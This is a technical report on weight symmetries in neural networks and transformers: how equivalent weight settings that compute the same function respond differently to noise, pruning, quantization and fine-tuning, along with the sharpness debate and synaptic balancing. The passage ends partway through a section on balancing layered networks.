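# Weight symmetries and the robustness of neural networks: what can be gained without changing the model's outputs

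## Different weights that compute the same function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. For almost every network in use, infinitely many other settings of the weights give exactly the same output for every possible input, and a short calculation converts one setting into another.

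Weight settings that compute the same function are interchangeable as long as nobody changes them. But people shrink models, round their weights, train them further, and sometimes deliberately damage whatever makes a model refuse dangerous requests. These changes can affect equivalent settings very differently. Engineers have used this for years to compress models with less damage, and safety researchers have more recently asked whether it could also make a released model's safety training harder to undo.

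### Networks, and what people do to them after training

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each result separately. The outputs are the layer's activations, and each position in the list of outputs is a neuron. A neuron has incoming weights, which determine its value along with any bias, and outgoing weights, which multiply that value in the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer. The simplest common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

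Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each weight.

Four things commonly happen to a model after training. Pruning sets some weights to zero to make the model smaller or faster. Quantization rounds weights or activations so that they can be stored with few bits. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data to teach a task or a style. Tampering deliberately changes a model's weights or activations to remove its safety behaviour, which developers trained in to prevent harm. Examples of safety behaviour are refusing dangerous requests and lacking knowledge that the developers removed on purpose. Tampering is often fine-tuning for a harmful purpose, and anyone who can download the weights can try it.

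### Weight symmetries

A weight symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) write this condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and x, where θ is all the weights, g is the change and x is the input. Two settings of the weights connected by such a change are called equivalent weights. Reparameterization is a broader term that means writing the same model in other coordinates, either by changing its weights or by changing the basis used to train them.

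Preserving the outputs on every input matters a lot for safety. The survey also describes looser symmetries, which preserve only the total loss, the outputs on one batch of data, or an average over a distribution. A model changed in one of these looser ways could pass every ordinary test and still answer a rare and dangerous question differently.

The most obvious weight symmetry is swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer then adds the same terms in a different order. A layer of h neurons has h! such orderings. They matter a lot for comparing or merging two networks, but they are almost useless for robustness because every weight keeps its size.

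Rescaling is more interesting. Take a single ReLU neuron with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v. For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z), because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. Therefore

v·ReLU(ux) = (v/a)·ReLU(aux).

With a bias b, the neuron computes v·ReLU(ux + b), and b must be multiplied by the same factor a as u. So a neuron with u = 2, v = 3 and bias b is equivalent to one with u = 200, v = 0.03 and bias 100b. Each neuron has its own a, so a layer with 4,096 ReLU neurons has 4,096 factors that can be changed independently without changing the output. One choice of these factors gives balanced weights, where each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal size under some stated measure. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, checked the identity numerically on a toy network with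 20 hidden neurons. Across 200 random rescalings, the average change in output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

Where two linear maps follow each other with nothing nonlinear in between, the freedom is far larger. If the network multiplies an input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, any invertible matrix G can go in the middle along with its inverse:

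xAB = x(AG)(G⁻¹B).

Rescaling n neurons gives n free numbers, while an n-by-n matrix G gives n² and can rotate and mix the intermediate values as well as stretch them. The same freedom exists in low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices that people often train instead of the full weights when fine-tuning.

The activation function determines which of these cases applies. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked which invertible matrices M, applied before the activation function, have the same effect as some matrix N applied after it. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only swaps and positive rescalings do, and with the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), only swaps. In a small image classifier, they transformed one layer with either a random swap-and-rescale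 or a random rotation, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The later layers recovered much more of the lost accuracy after the swap-and-rescale, as the theory predicts, because an exact correction exists only in that case.

Most current language models use smoother functions similar to ReLU, such as SiLU and GELU, instead of ReLU itself or the sigmoid. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, and GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both are close to ReLU far from zero, but they bend near zero, and the bend has a fixed width. Scaling the input therefore doesn't scale the output by a constant factor. Doubling the input to SiLU multiplies the output by 2.41 at z = 1 but by 2.00 at z = 10. No single change to the outgoing weight can undo a factor that depends on the input, so these neurons can't be rescaled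 exactly.

ReLU networks sometimes have symmetries beyond swapping neurons and rescaling their weights. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 0 and bias 0 always outputs zero, and so does one with incoming weight 0 and bias −1, but no swap or rescaling turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues report that two-layer ReLU networks have only swaps and rescalings, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on along the same boundary. Some deeper networks do have other, hidden symmetries. In experiments, these become more common as depth grows and less common as layers get wider.

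### What survives in a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. This vector passes through a stack of blocks, each of which adds its contribution to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. A normalization step usually rescales the vector to a standard size before each part.

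In each of attention's parallel heads, a query matrix Q and a key matrix K determine how much one token draws on another, and a value matrix V and an output matrix O determine what it receives. If no position information is applied inside the head, Q and K affect the output only through the product QKᵀ. Replacing Q with QG and K with K(G⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix G, leaves this product unchanged because QG·G⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ. The same kind of substitution works for V and O, because attention only takes weighted averages of the value vectors and averaging is linear. Reordering whole heads also leaves the output unchanged.

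For this plain form of attention, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that any two weight settings that compute the same function differ only by head swaps and these invertible maps, provided the matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions.

Most recent models, however, use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. This rotation comes between Q and K, so most choices of G no longer cancel. Tran and colleagues prove that G can now only rotate and scale within each pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates together, without mixing pairs. For a head with 128 dimensions, that cuts the query-key freedom from 16,384 numbers to 128. RoPE does not affect the value-output freedom. Grouped-query attention,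 a memory-saving design in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, also requires all the heads in a group to use the same transformation.

In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) counts the directions in attention's weight space that have no effect on the output. Without RoPE, their number is half the number of attention weights when there is a single head, and 1/(2H) of it when there are H heads of the usual size, or about 1.6% with 32 heads. RoPE reduces the number further. Even a small share of directions allows large changes, because the weights can grow or shrink by any factor along each scaling direction.

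A normalization layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a linear map comes next, so multiplying a gain by some number and dividing the matching weights of that map by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a complete language model block by block and mentions this rescaling as an addition to its main list of symmetries. The main list includes reordering the coordinates of the residual stream, provided every block uses the same new order.

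In models that use RMSNorm, such as Llama and Qwen, the whole residual stream can also be rotated. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change. *ARO* (2026) uses this fact to show that a transformer keeps its function if all its matrices rotate together. Full rotation requires first folding RMSNorm's gains into the neighbouring weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, as they do in practice, only reorderings and sign flips preserve the function. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which leaves only reorderings and a sign flip of all coordinates at once.

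Scaling everything that comes before a normalization layer only roughly preserves the function. Normalization cancels the overall size of its input, but implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and scaling one block's contribution changes its share of the running sum. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, leaves these near-symmetries out of his experiments for reasons like these.

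An MLP that uses SiLU can still be rescaled if it is gated. In the gated layers that many current models use, known as SwiGLU, each channel multiplies SiLU of a gate value by a linear value from the up-projection, and a down-projection maps the product back to the residual stream. The up-projection value never passes through SiLU, so multiplying a channel's up-projection weights by a nonzero constant c and dividing its down-projection weights by c leaves the output unchanged. Gated layers therefore have one exact rescaling per channel, as ReLU layers do, but it does not involve the gate weights. Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *GaugeQuant* that a rotation cannot be moved back through SiLU and the gate multiplication into the earlier weights, because a rotation mixes channels and both operations act on each channel separately.

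### What "free" means

In this report, a change of weights is free if it requires no retraining and leaves the model's outputs identical in exact arithmetic. A free change loses no capability, because the same function gets the same score on every benchmark. It also cannot improve the model's current behaviour. If the model answered a dangerous question before the change, it will answer it afterwards. Any benefit can appear only later, when somebody disturbs the weights.

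Weight changes that preserve a model's function on paper can still have drawbacks, the mildest of which is rounding error. Sweeney found that reordering and sign-flipping the residual streams of seven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, shifted their raw output scores by at most 0.000128. (Flipping signs independently in a LayerNorm model, which is not a symmetry, shifted them by 105.8.) Rounding differences rarely matter, but in one of Kim's tests on GPT-2-large, a query-key rescaling changed the top next-token prediction in about one case in 2,000. At very low precision, the original and changed weights no longer compute the same function, because rounding a rotated matrix gives a different result from rotating a rounded one. People who quantize models exploit this difference.

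Rotating the weights can also slow the model down. A value-output rotation folds into the existing weights, so it adds no running time. For the MLP, Bento and Seabra could fold in only half of the rotation, and performing the other half during inference increased the MLP block's running time by 3.2% to 5.1%.

The most serious drawback is for people who want to train the model further. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) enlarge selected weight matrices to slow harmful fine-tuning. In standard architectures, scaling the input to an activation function generally does not scale its output by the same factor, so they insert extra layers that cancel the enlargement. The outputs stay the same, but the model is bigger, and harmless fine-tuning slows down too, such as when a hospital adapts the model to its own records.

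Weights that compute the same function can behave differently once they are changed. The neuron with u = 1 and v = 1 and its equivalent with u = 10 and v = 0.1 both output x for a positive input x. Adding 0.1 to each outgoing weight makes the original output 1.1x and its equivalent output 2x. The same thing happens in large models. Kim rescaled the queries and keys of ELECTRA, a language model trained here to classify film reviews. The rescaling left every prediction unchanged, but it changed the gradients and therefore which 22 attention heads were chosen for pruning. The two choices differed in four heads. One pruned model classified 94.84% of the reviews correctly and the other 50.92%, about the same as random guessing.

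## Which perturbations rescaling can soften

Rescaling makes some perturbations of a network's weights much less harmful and has no effect on others. The difference depends mostly on how the size of the perturbation relates to the size of the weight. An absolute perturbation has the same typical size whatever the weight, such as an error of about 0.01 on every weight. A relative perturbation grows in proportion to the weight, such as an error of about 1%.

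### One neuron, two kinds of noise

Take the ReLU neuron f = v·ReLU(ux) with input x = 1 and positive weights, so that its output is simply uv. Small random errors δu and δv in the two weights change the output by

(u + δu)(v + δv) − uv ≈ v·δu + u·δv.

Each weight multiplies the error in the other. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the output error has standard deviation σ√(u² + v²).

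Suppose σ is 0.01. With u = 0.1 and v = 10, the output error is about 0.1, almost all of it from the error in u, which v multiplies by ten. With u = v = 1, the neuron computes the same function, but the output error is only about 0.014, roughly seven times smaller. No other rescaling gives a smaller error, because u² + v² is smallest at u = v when the product uv is fixed.

Now suppose the noise is relative, so that u is off by a random fraction ε₁ and v by ε₂. The output error is about uv(ε₁ + ε₂), and rescaling doesn't change it because the product uv stays the same. Noise of 1% gives an output error of about 0.014 in both settings.

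The same is true of whole networks, however large the relative errors are. A rescaling multiplies each weight by one number, a relative error multiplies it by another, and the order doesn't matter. So if we apply the same relative errors to two networks that differ by a rescaling, the perturbed networks still compute the same function as each other.

### The best scale depends on the data

A real neuron has many incoming and outgoing weights. Let u be a vector of d incoming weights and v a vector of m outgoing weights, with no bias, and add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. When the neuron is on, noise in the incoming weights shifts its value with variance σ²‖x‖², and the outgoing weights pass that shift on. Noise in the outgoing weights adds an error with variance σ²(u·x)² to each of the m outputs. Averaged over the data, the squared output error is about

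σ²(P‖v‖² + mZ).

Here P is the average of ‖x‖², counting inputs that leave the neuron off as zero, and Z is the average of ReLU(u·x)². Multiplying u by a and dividing v by a turns this into σ²(P‖v‖²/a² + a²mZ). The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives

a⁴ = P‖v‖² / (mZ).

This assumes the noise is small and ignores inputs so close to the neuron's threshold that noise would switch the neuron on or off. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

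The best setting therefore equalizes the error from the two sets of weights, not necessarily their norms. With independent standard normal inputs, for example, the optimum is ‖u‖²/d = ‖v‖²/m, so a neuron with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs should have an incoming norm ten times its outgoing norm.

The optimum can also move when only the data change. Let u = (1, 0) and v = 1, so the norms are equal. If every input is (1, 0), these weights are already optimal. If every input is (1, 3), the neuron still outputs 1, but the input triples any noise on the zero weight. The best choice becomes a = 1.78, which lowers the output noise by about 24%.

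In a deep network, later layers amplify some errors and suppress others, so the effect on the loss is a more sensible measure. At a minimum of the loss, adding small independent noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the expected loss by σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures along each weight. *Minimum sharpness* (Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi, 2021) derives the smallest trace that rescaling whole layers can reach in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying a layer's weights by α divides its share of the trace by α², and the factors for all the layers must multiply to 1 to preserve the function. The total is smallest when all layers have equal shares. For instance, two layers with shares of 100 and 1 can be rescaled to have shares of 10 each, which reduces the total from 101 to 20.

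These shares also depend on the data. Balancing methods, such as the synaptic balancing described in the next section, equalize a chosen cost. They minimize the effect of noise only to the extent that this cost tracks the shares.

### Rotations and isotropic noise

Between two consecutive linear maps A and B, such as attention's value and output matrices, the invertible matrix in the middle can be a rotation R, whose inverse is its transpose Rᵀ. Add noise matrices M and N, whose entries are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance:

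x(AR + M)(RᵀB + N) = x(A + MRᵀ)(B + RN).

This noise is isotropic, meaning it has no preferred direction, so MRᵀ has the same distribution as M, and RN the same as N. The rotated network is therefore exactly as sensitive to the noise as the original.

Much of the freedom in attention is irrelevant to isotropic noise. Any invertible matrix G is a symmetric stretch followed by a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and only the stretch affects how much damage the noise does. For a 128-dimensional value-output pair, the stretch accounts for 8,256 of G's 16,384 free parameters.

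Rotations matter for operations that treat each weight separately. Rotating the pair of weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rounding to whole numbers leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (0.71, 0.71) into (1, 1), a vector 41% too long. Setting the smaller weight to zero also leaves (1, 0) unchanged, but setting either weight of the rotated pair to zero removes half its squared length. Rotating (0.71, 0.71) back to (1, 0) avoids both errors, so a rotation can help or hurt depending on the weights.

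### Noise in real hardware

Analog chips store weights as physical quantities, such as the conductance of a memory cell, which drift and fluctuate. *ASSERT* (2026) fits a noise model to measurements from several chips and gets a variance of α|W| + β for a weight W, where α and β are constants. This lies between absolute and relative noise. If the α term dominates, moving the one-neuron example from (0.1, 10) to (1, 1) cuts the output noise by a factor of 2.2, compared with 7 under absolute noise. The chips also add noise to each computed output. A neuron with larger incoming weights has a stronger signal relative to that noise, so the best scale shifts towards larger incoming weights.

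The effect of rescaling also depends on how the chip maps weights to memory cells. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a model by Le Gallo and colleagues in which the noise from writing a weight depends on both that weight and the largest weight in its column of the memory array. Each column holds one neuron's incoming weights. If multiplying a column's weights by a factor multiplies their noise by the same factor, rescaling a neuron leaves the relative noise in its incoming weights unchanged. Its outgoing weights share columns with other neurons' weights, so rescaling can still help there.

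Rounding weights to an evenly spaced grid produces errors of up to half a step, whatever the size of the weight. The error is absolute if the step is fixed, but software usually sets the step from the largest weight in a group. If the group is one neuron's incoming weights, the step scales with them, so rescaling doesn't reduce their relative error. If the group is a whole matrix, one neuron with oversized weights makes the grid coarser for every neuron, so shrinking its weights reduces the rounding errors of the rest. Floating-point formats space their numbers more widely as the numbers grow, so rounding errors are roughly proportional to the size of the weight.

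Random bit errors in memory are a more extreme case. In an 8-bit integer format, flipping a given bit changes the weight by a fixed number of steps, from 1 for the lowest bit to 128 for the highest, so the perturbation is absolute but sometimes very large. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, flipping most of the bits causes relative errors. But flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a typical weight below 1 by about 3 × 10³⁸, and no sensible rescaling protects against that.

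### The sharpness dispute

The same algebra also led to a long argument about why trained networks generalize, or perform well on data they haven't seen. According to a popular conjecture from the 1990s, networks generalize better at flat minima, where the loss stays low as the weights move, than at sharp ones, where it rises steeply. Researchers usually measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian or its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction.

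Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling can make measures of flatness almost arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α divides the incoming curvature by α² and multiplies the outgoing curvature by α². They proved that rescaling can raise the largest curvature at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian above any chosen number. In the one-neuron example with loss ½(uv − 1)², the largest curvature at a minimum is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (0.1, 10). They also showed that the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, because it extends along all the equivalent weight settings.

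This is a serious problem for the theory of generalization, since equivalent weights make identical predictions on new data and must generalize equally well. It is not a problem for weight noise, because the setting (0.1, 10) is more fragile under absolute noise and the curvature correctly reflects that.

### Measures that rescaling cannot change

Researchers responded with measures of sharpness that give equivalent weights the same value. In *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) use relative perturbations instead of absolute ones, measuring how the output responds when each weight changes by a fraction of itself. They also derive a bound on the error on new data that rescaling leaves unchanged, whereas some earlier work had fixed the sharpness measure but still had scale-dependent terms in its error bounds. Ibayashi and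 colleagues instead define sharpness as the smallest trace among equivalent weights. For networks trained on handwritten digits with partly shuffled labels, this number tracked the gap between training and test accuracy about as well as an earlier invariant measure.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that even invariant sharpness is a poor indicator of generalization in modern settings. They found clear positive correlations only in restricted cases, such as one type of image network trained with a specific recipe. The correlations were much weaker for vision transformers.

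da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, suspected that the measures still missed most of a transformer's symmetries. Relative perturbations account for rescaling single weights or neurons, but not for attention's invertible matrices. Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all the settings that these matrices connect as a single point and measures how much the loss can rise within a fixed distance of it. They compared the measures using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when sharper models have a larger gap between training and test error. For 72 image models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the correlation went from −0.41 with the older adaptive measure to −0.71 with geodesic sharpness. For 35 language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it went from 0.06 to 0.38.

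Accounting for attention's symmetries revealed a stronger relationship between sharpness and generalization, but its direction changed between tasks. The sharpest models generalized best among image models, while the flattest did among language models. According to da Silva and colleagues, this limits the measure's use as a predictor until someone can explain the change in direction.

More recent work has focused on theory. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) defines curvature for small networks after removing the directions in weight space that don't change the function. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) proves that flatness of this kind limits how fast the output changes with the input, and that under further assumptions this limits the error on new data. The theorems require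 a network that fits its training data exactly. Miyagawa used a network with ten hidden neurons to test the part that links flatness to stable training, and the predicted bound held in all 11 stable cases. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) penalizes sharpness and weight norm together. Rescaling that lowers one often raises the other, so their combination is less sensitive to scale, though not fully invariant.

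*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) recounts a 2023 analysis showing that sharpness stays the same under any change of coordinates, provided the rule for measuring distance between weights changes with them. A theorist can change that rule freely, but an engineer with a noisy chip can't, because rescaling the weights doesn't rescale the chip's absolute noise. Equivalent weights can therefore generalize equally well but differ greatly in robustness.

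### Path-lifting and a bound on output change

Invariant quantities are still useful for guarantees. The path-lifting of a ReLU network, written Φ(θ), lists the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output. If the network has biases, Φ also includes paths that start at the hidden neurons. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each path through it and divides the next by the same number, so Φ doesn't change. In the one-neuron example, Φ is uv.

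Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use path-lifting to limit how far the output can move when the weights change from θ to θ′. If f is the network's function, then for every input x,

‖f(θ, x) − f(θ′, x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁.

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs. On the right, ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the input, and the last factor is the sum of the absolute changes in the path products. As long as the same neurons stay on, a ReLU network's output is a sum of path products times inputs. The proof uses this fact by changing the weights gradually from θ to θ′ and adding up the output changes between the points where neurons switch on or off.

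The bound requires that no weight changes sign, although weights may become zero. Without this condition the bound can fail. The settings u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 both have Φ = 1, so the bound would put their outputs at distance zero, but at x = 1 one network outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Pruning and ordinary rounding satisfy the condition, but Gaussian noise often flips the signs of small weights. The bound can still cover such flips in two steps, by moving the flipped weights first to zero and then to their new values, but the distances for the two steps add up.

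Gonon and colleagues' theorem covers ReLU networks with pooling, skip connections and batch normalization, but not attention, so it doesn't apply to transformers. A large network has too many paths to compute the distance by listing them. But when every weight of θ′ is at most as large in absolute value as the matching weight of θ, the distance is the difference between the two path norms, the sums of all absolute path products. Computing each norm takes one pass through the network. This shortcut covers pruning and rounding every weight towards zero, and a similar one covers rounding every weight away from zero. A later section covers the pruning rule they derive from the bound.

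Older bounds on the difference between two networks' outputs used the largest change in any single weight. Rescaling one of the networks can make such a bound arbitrarily large while the actual output difference stays the same. The bound is then too pessimistic to be useful, but it is still valid. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows why invariance and validity need to be checked separately. An earlier robustness certificate, meant to guarantee how far an input can move before the loss rises by a set amount, relied on a formula that changes under a symmetry of the final layer. Adding the same vector to every row of that layer's weights leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but can make the formula's value arbitrarily large. The certificate also wrongly left out the loss's first-order response to a change in the input. In Opazo's counterexample, the loss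 rose over 210 times more than the certificate allowed, and removing the dependence on the symmetry would not have fixed this.

A valid invariant bound can certify that a particular pruned or rounded network stays close to the original, but it cannot rank equivalent weights because it is invariant. Φ equals 1 at both (0.1, 10) and (1, 1), so any score based on Φ alone is the same for both. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the weights will change. Adding 0.01 to u raises uv to 1.1 for (0.1, 10) and to 1.01 for (1, 1), and the bound correctly allows a change ten times larger for (0.1, 10).

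Choosing a scale therefore requires a quantity that varies between equivalent weights. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses the path kernel to pick a rescaling that improves training. The path kernel measures how strongly the path products respond to changes in individual weights. For the one-neuron network without a bias, it is u² + v², which also determines the neuron's sensitivity to absolute noise.

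## Balancing the weights of a trained network

Balancing methods rescale the neurons of a trained network to find the equivalent weights that minimize some total measure of the weights, such as their sum of squares. The most complete theory of how this affects robustness comes from neuroscience. In *Synaptic balancing*, first posted in 2021, Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) asked how a brain circuit could become more tolerant of its own noise without forgetting what it has learned. They wanted a rule that works for any task and needs no signal about how well the circuit is performing.

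### Rescaling a recurrent network

Their model is a recurrent network, in which neurons feed back into one another and activity evolves over time. If x lists the activity of N neurons, u is the input and y the output, then

τ dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x) + W_in u, and y = W_out x.

Here τ sets how fast activity changes, φ is ReLU or another function that scales in the same way, and Jᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The −x term makes activity fade when nothing drives it.

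Rescaling works as it does in a layered network, except that one neuron's outgoing weights are other neurons' incoming weights. Give each neuron i a number hᵢ, its log-scale. Divide all its incoming weights by e^(hᵢ) and multiply all its outgoing weights by the same factor. A connection between two neurons gets one factor from each end:

Jᵢⱼ → Jᵢⱼ e^(hⱼ − hᵢ).

The activity of neuron i is then smaller by a factor of e^(hᵢ) at every moment, and the output is unchanged. No connection appears, disappears or changes sign. The product of the weights around any closed loop also stays the same, because the factors cancel.

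### Sensitivity to noise in the activity

Suppose we add a little Gaussian noise to every neuron's activity, with the same variance for each. The right-hand side of the equation for dx/dt, which Stock and colleagues write as f, then changes too. They define the network's sensitivity S as the average squared size of that change divided by the variance of the noise, in the limit of small noise. This equals

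S = average of ‖∂f/∂x‖²,

where ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian, the matrix of responses of each component of f to each neuron's activity, and ‖·‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The average runs over the states that the network visits during its task. Multiplying this out gives

S = Σᵢⱼ σⱼ²Jᵢⱼ² − 2 Σᵢ μᵢJᵢᵢ + N.

Here μᵢ is the average slope of φ at neuron i and σᵢ² is the average squared slope. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so both averages equal the fraction of time the neuron is on.

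In general this would be hard to minimize, because changing the weights changes the activity and therefore the σ's. Rescaling avoids the problem, since a neuron that is on stays on when its activity is multiplied by a positive factor. Rescaling also leaves the self-connections Jᵢᵢ unchanged, so only the first sum varies. Each of its terms starts at the value cᵢⱼ = σⱼ²Jᵢⱼ², which rescaling multiplies by e^(2(hⱼ − hᵢ)).

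S is a sum of exponentials of linear functions of the log-scales, with positive coefficients, so it is convex. Any point where its gradient is zero is therefore a global minimum, and gradient descent on the log-scales can't get stuck at a worse solution.

### The balancing rule

Gradient descent on S leads to a simple rule. For each neuron k, let gₖ be the total cost of its incoming connections minus the total cost of its outgoing ones. With a suitable unit of time, hₖ changes at the rate gₖ, and each connection follows

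dJᵢⱼ/dt = Jᵢⱼ(gⱼ − gᵢ).

If the penalty on a neuron's incoming weights is larger than the penalty on its outgoing weights, balancing scales the incoming weights down and the outgoing weights up. The process stops when the two penalties are equal at every neuron, which is the balance condition.

These computations are all local. A connection's cost depends only on its own weight and on how often the sending neuron is on, and each neuron adds up only the costs of its own connections. This locality matters for the biology, and it also lets an engineer apply the method with little computation, using some typical inputs to measure the σ's but no labels or gradients of the loss.

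In a network of two neurons, for example, the connection from neuron 2 to neuron 1 might have a cost of 9 and the connection back a cost of 1. The total cost is then 10, with g₁ = 8 and g₂ = −8. Rescaling divides one cost by some factor and multiplies the other by the same factor, so their product stays at 9. The total is smallest, at 6, when both costs are 3. If both neurons are always on and the weights are positive, the weights go from 3 and 1 to about 1.73 each. Without self-connections, S is the total cost plus N, so S falls from 12 to 8.

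For larger networks, Stock and colleagues prove that the minimum total cost C* is at most

C − ‖g‖²/(8C),

where C is the initial total and ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared imbalances. In the two-neuron example, ‖g‖² is 128, so the bound guarantees a total of no more than 8.4. The true minimum of 6 is much better. They also prove a lower limit. C* can't go below the sum of √(cᵢⱼcⱼᵢ) over all pairs i and j, which is exactly 6 here. It follows that a network whose connections cost the same in both directions has nothing to gain.

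### Why the network must be strongly connected

A convex function doesn't always have a minimum. For instance, eʰ keeps falling as h goes to minus infinity. Stock and colleagues prove that balancing converges exponentially fast to a unique solution if the network is strongly connected, meaning that a path of connections with positive cost leads from every neuron to every other. Every connection then lies on a loop, so shrinking it enlarges another connection on that loop.

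A purely feedforward network has no loops. Suppose its only connection between neurons runs from neuron 2 to neuron 1. The rule shrinks this connection towards zero and compensates by enlarging neuron 2's input weights and neuron 1's output weights without limit. S includes neither set of weights, so it keeps falling, even though any noise in neuron 1 reaches the output through ever larger weights.

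This is partly because the noise studied here is in the activity instead of the weights. In the earlier example of the feedforward neuron v·ReLU(ux) with x = 1, noise δ in the activity while the neuron is on causes an output error of vδ. The setting u = 10, v = 0.1 is then 100 times less sensitive than u = 0.1, v = 10, and raising u further while lowering v to match would reduce the error more. Under absolute noise in the weights, those two settings are equally fragile and u = v = 1 is best, as the one-neuron calculation in the previous section showed.

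The theorem on synaptic balancing therefore doesn't directly cover pruning, rounding or fine-tuning, which all change weights. An error in an outgoing weight does damage in proportion to the activity of the sending neuron. The cost σⱼ²Jᵢⱼ² depends on how often that neuron is on but not on how active it is, so a network optimal for activity noise may be far from optimal for weight noise.

S measures how noise disturbs the network's internal dynamics, and Stock and colleagues acknowledge that lowering it may not make the output more robust. They expect the internal dynamics to matter most in long trials, where errors feed back and accumulate.

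### The experiment with 256 neurons

They tested this on networks of 256 ReLU neurons that had learned context-dependent integration. In each trial, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must output the running total of the signal the cue selects. They trained the networks by gradient descent for 1,600 iterations, with a penalty on the squared recurrent weights. They then measured how often each neuron was on in a separate set of trials, balanced the weights, and ran the original and balanced networks with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise in their activity.

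Without noise, the two versions performed identically. As the noise grew, both got worse, but the original networks got worse faster. Stock and colleagues plot the ratio of the two losses at each noise level for several networks, but in the text they describe the deterioration of the balanced ones only as "noticeably attenuated". The direction of the effect is clear for one task and one size of network. Balancing the weights improved S, and it also improved task performance under noise, which the theorem didn't guarantee.

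I would expect the gain to be modest in most large networks, and the paper gives some reason to think so.

Its appendix shows that the relative reduction in total cost shrinks as the rank of the weight matrix rises. Much of this is due to chance, because in a network with 256 neurons and fresh random weights, the sum of each neuron's squared incoming weights is already close to the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If all neurons are active equally often, the paper's approximation for nearly balanced networks implies a reduction of only about 0.4%.

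Balancing can help more when some neurons are active more often than others. Suppose all the weights are equally large, but half the neurons are on 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The frequently active neurons pass on more noise, so balancing shrinks their outgoing weights, and the variable part of S falls by 20%. S as a whole falls by less because it also includes the constant N.

### Balancing layered networks

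Balancing does work in feedforward networks if the cost includes the first and last layers. Inputs and outputs have fixed scales, so a neuron can no longer push its cost out of the sum. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, minimize the sum of |w|^p over all the weights, usually with p = 2. (The lead authors of the two Stock papers are different people.)

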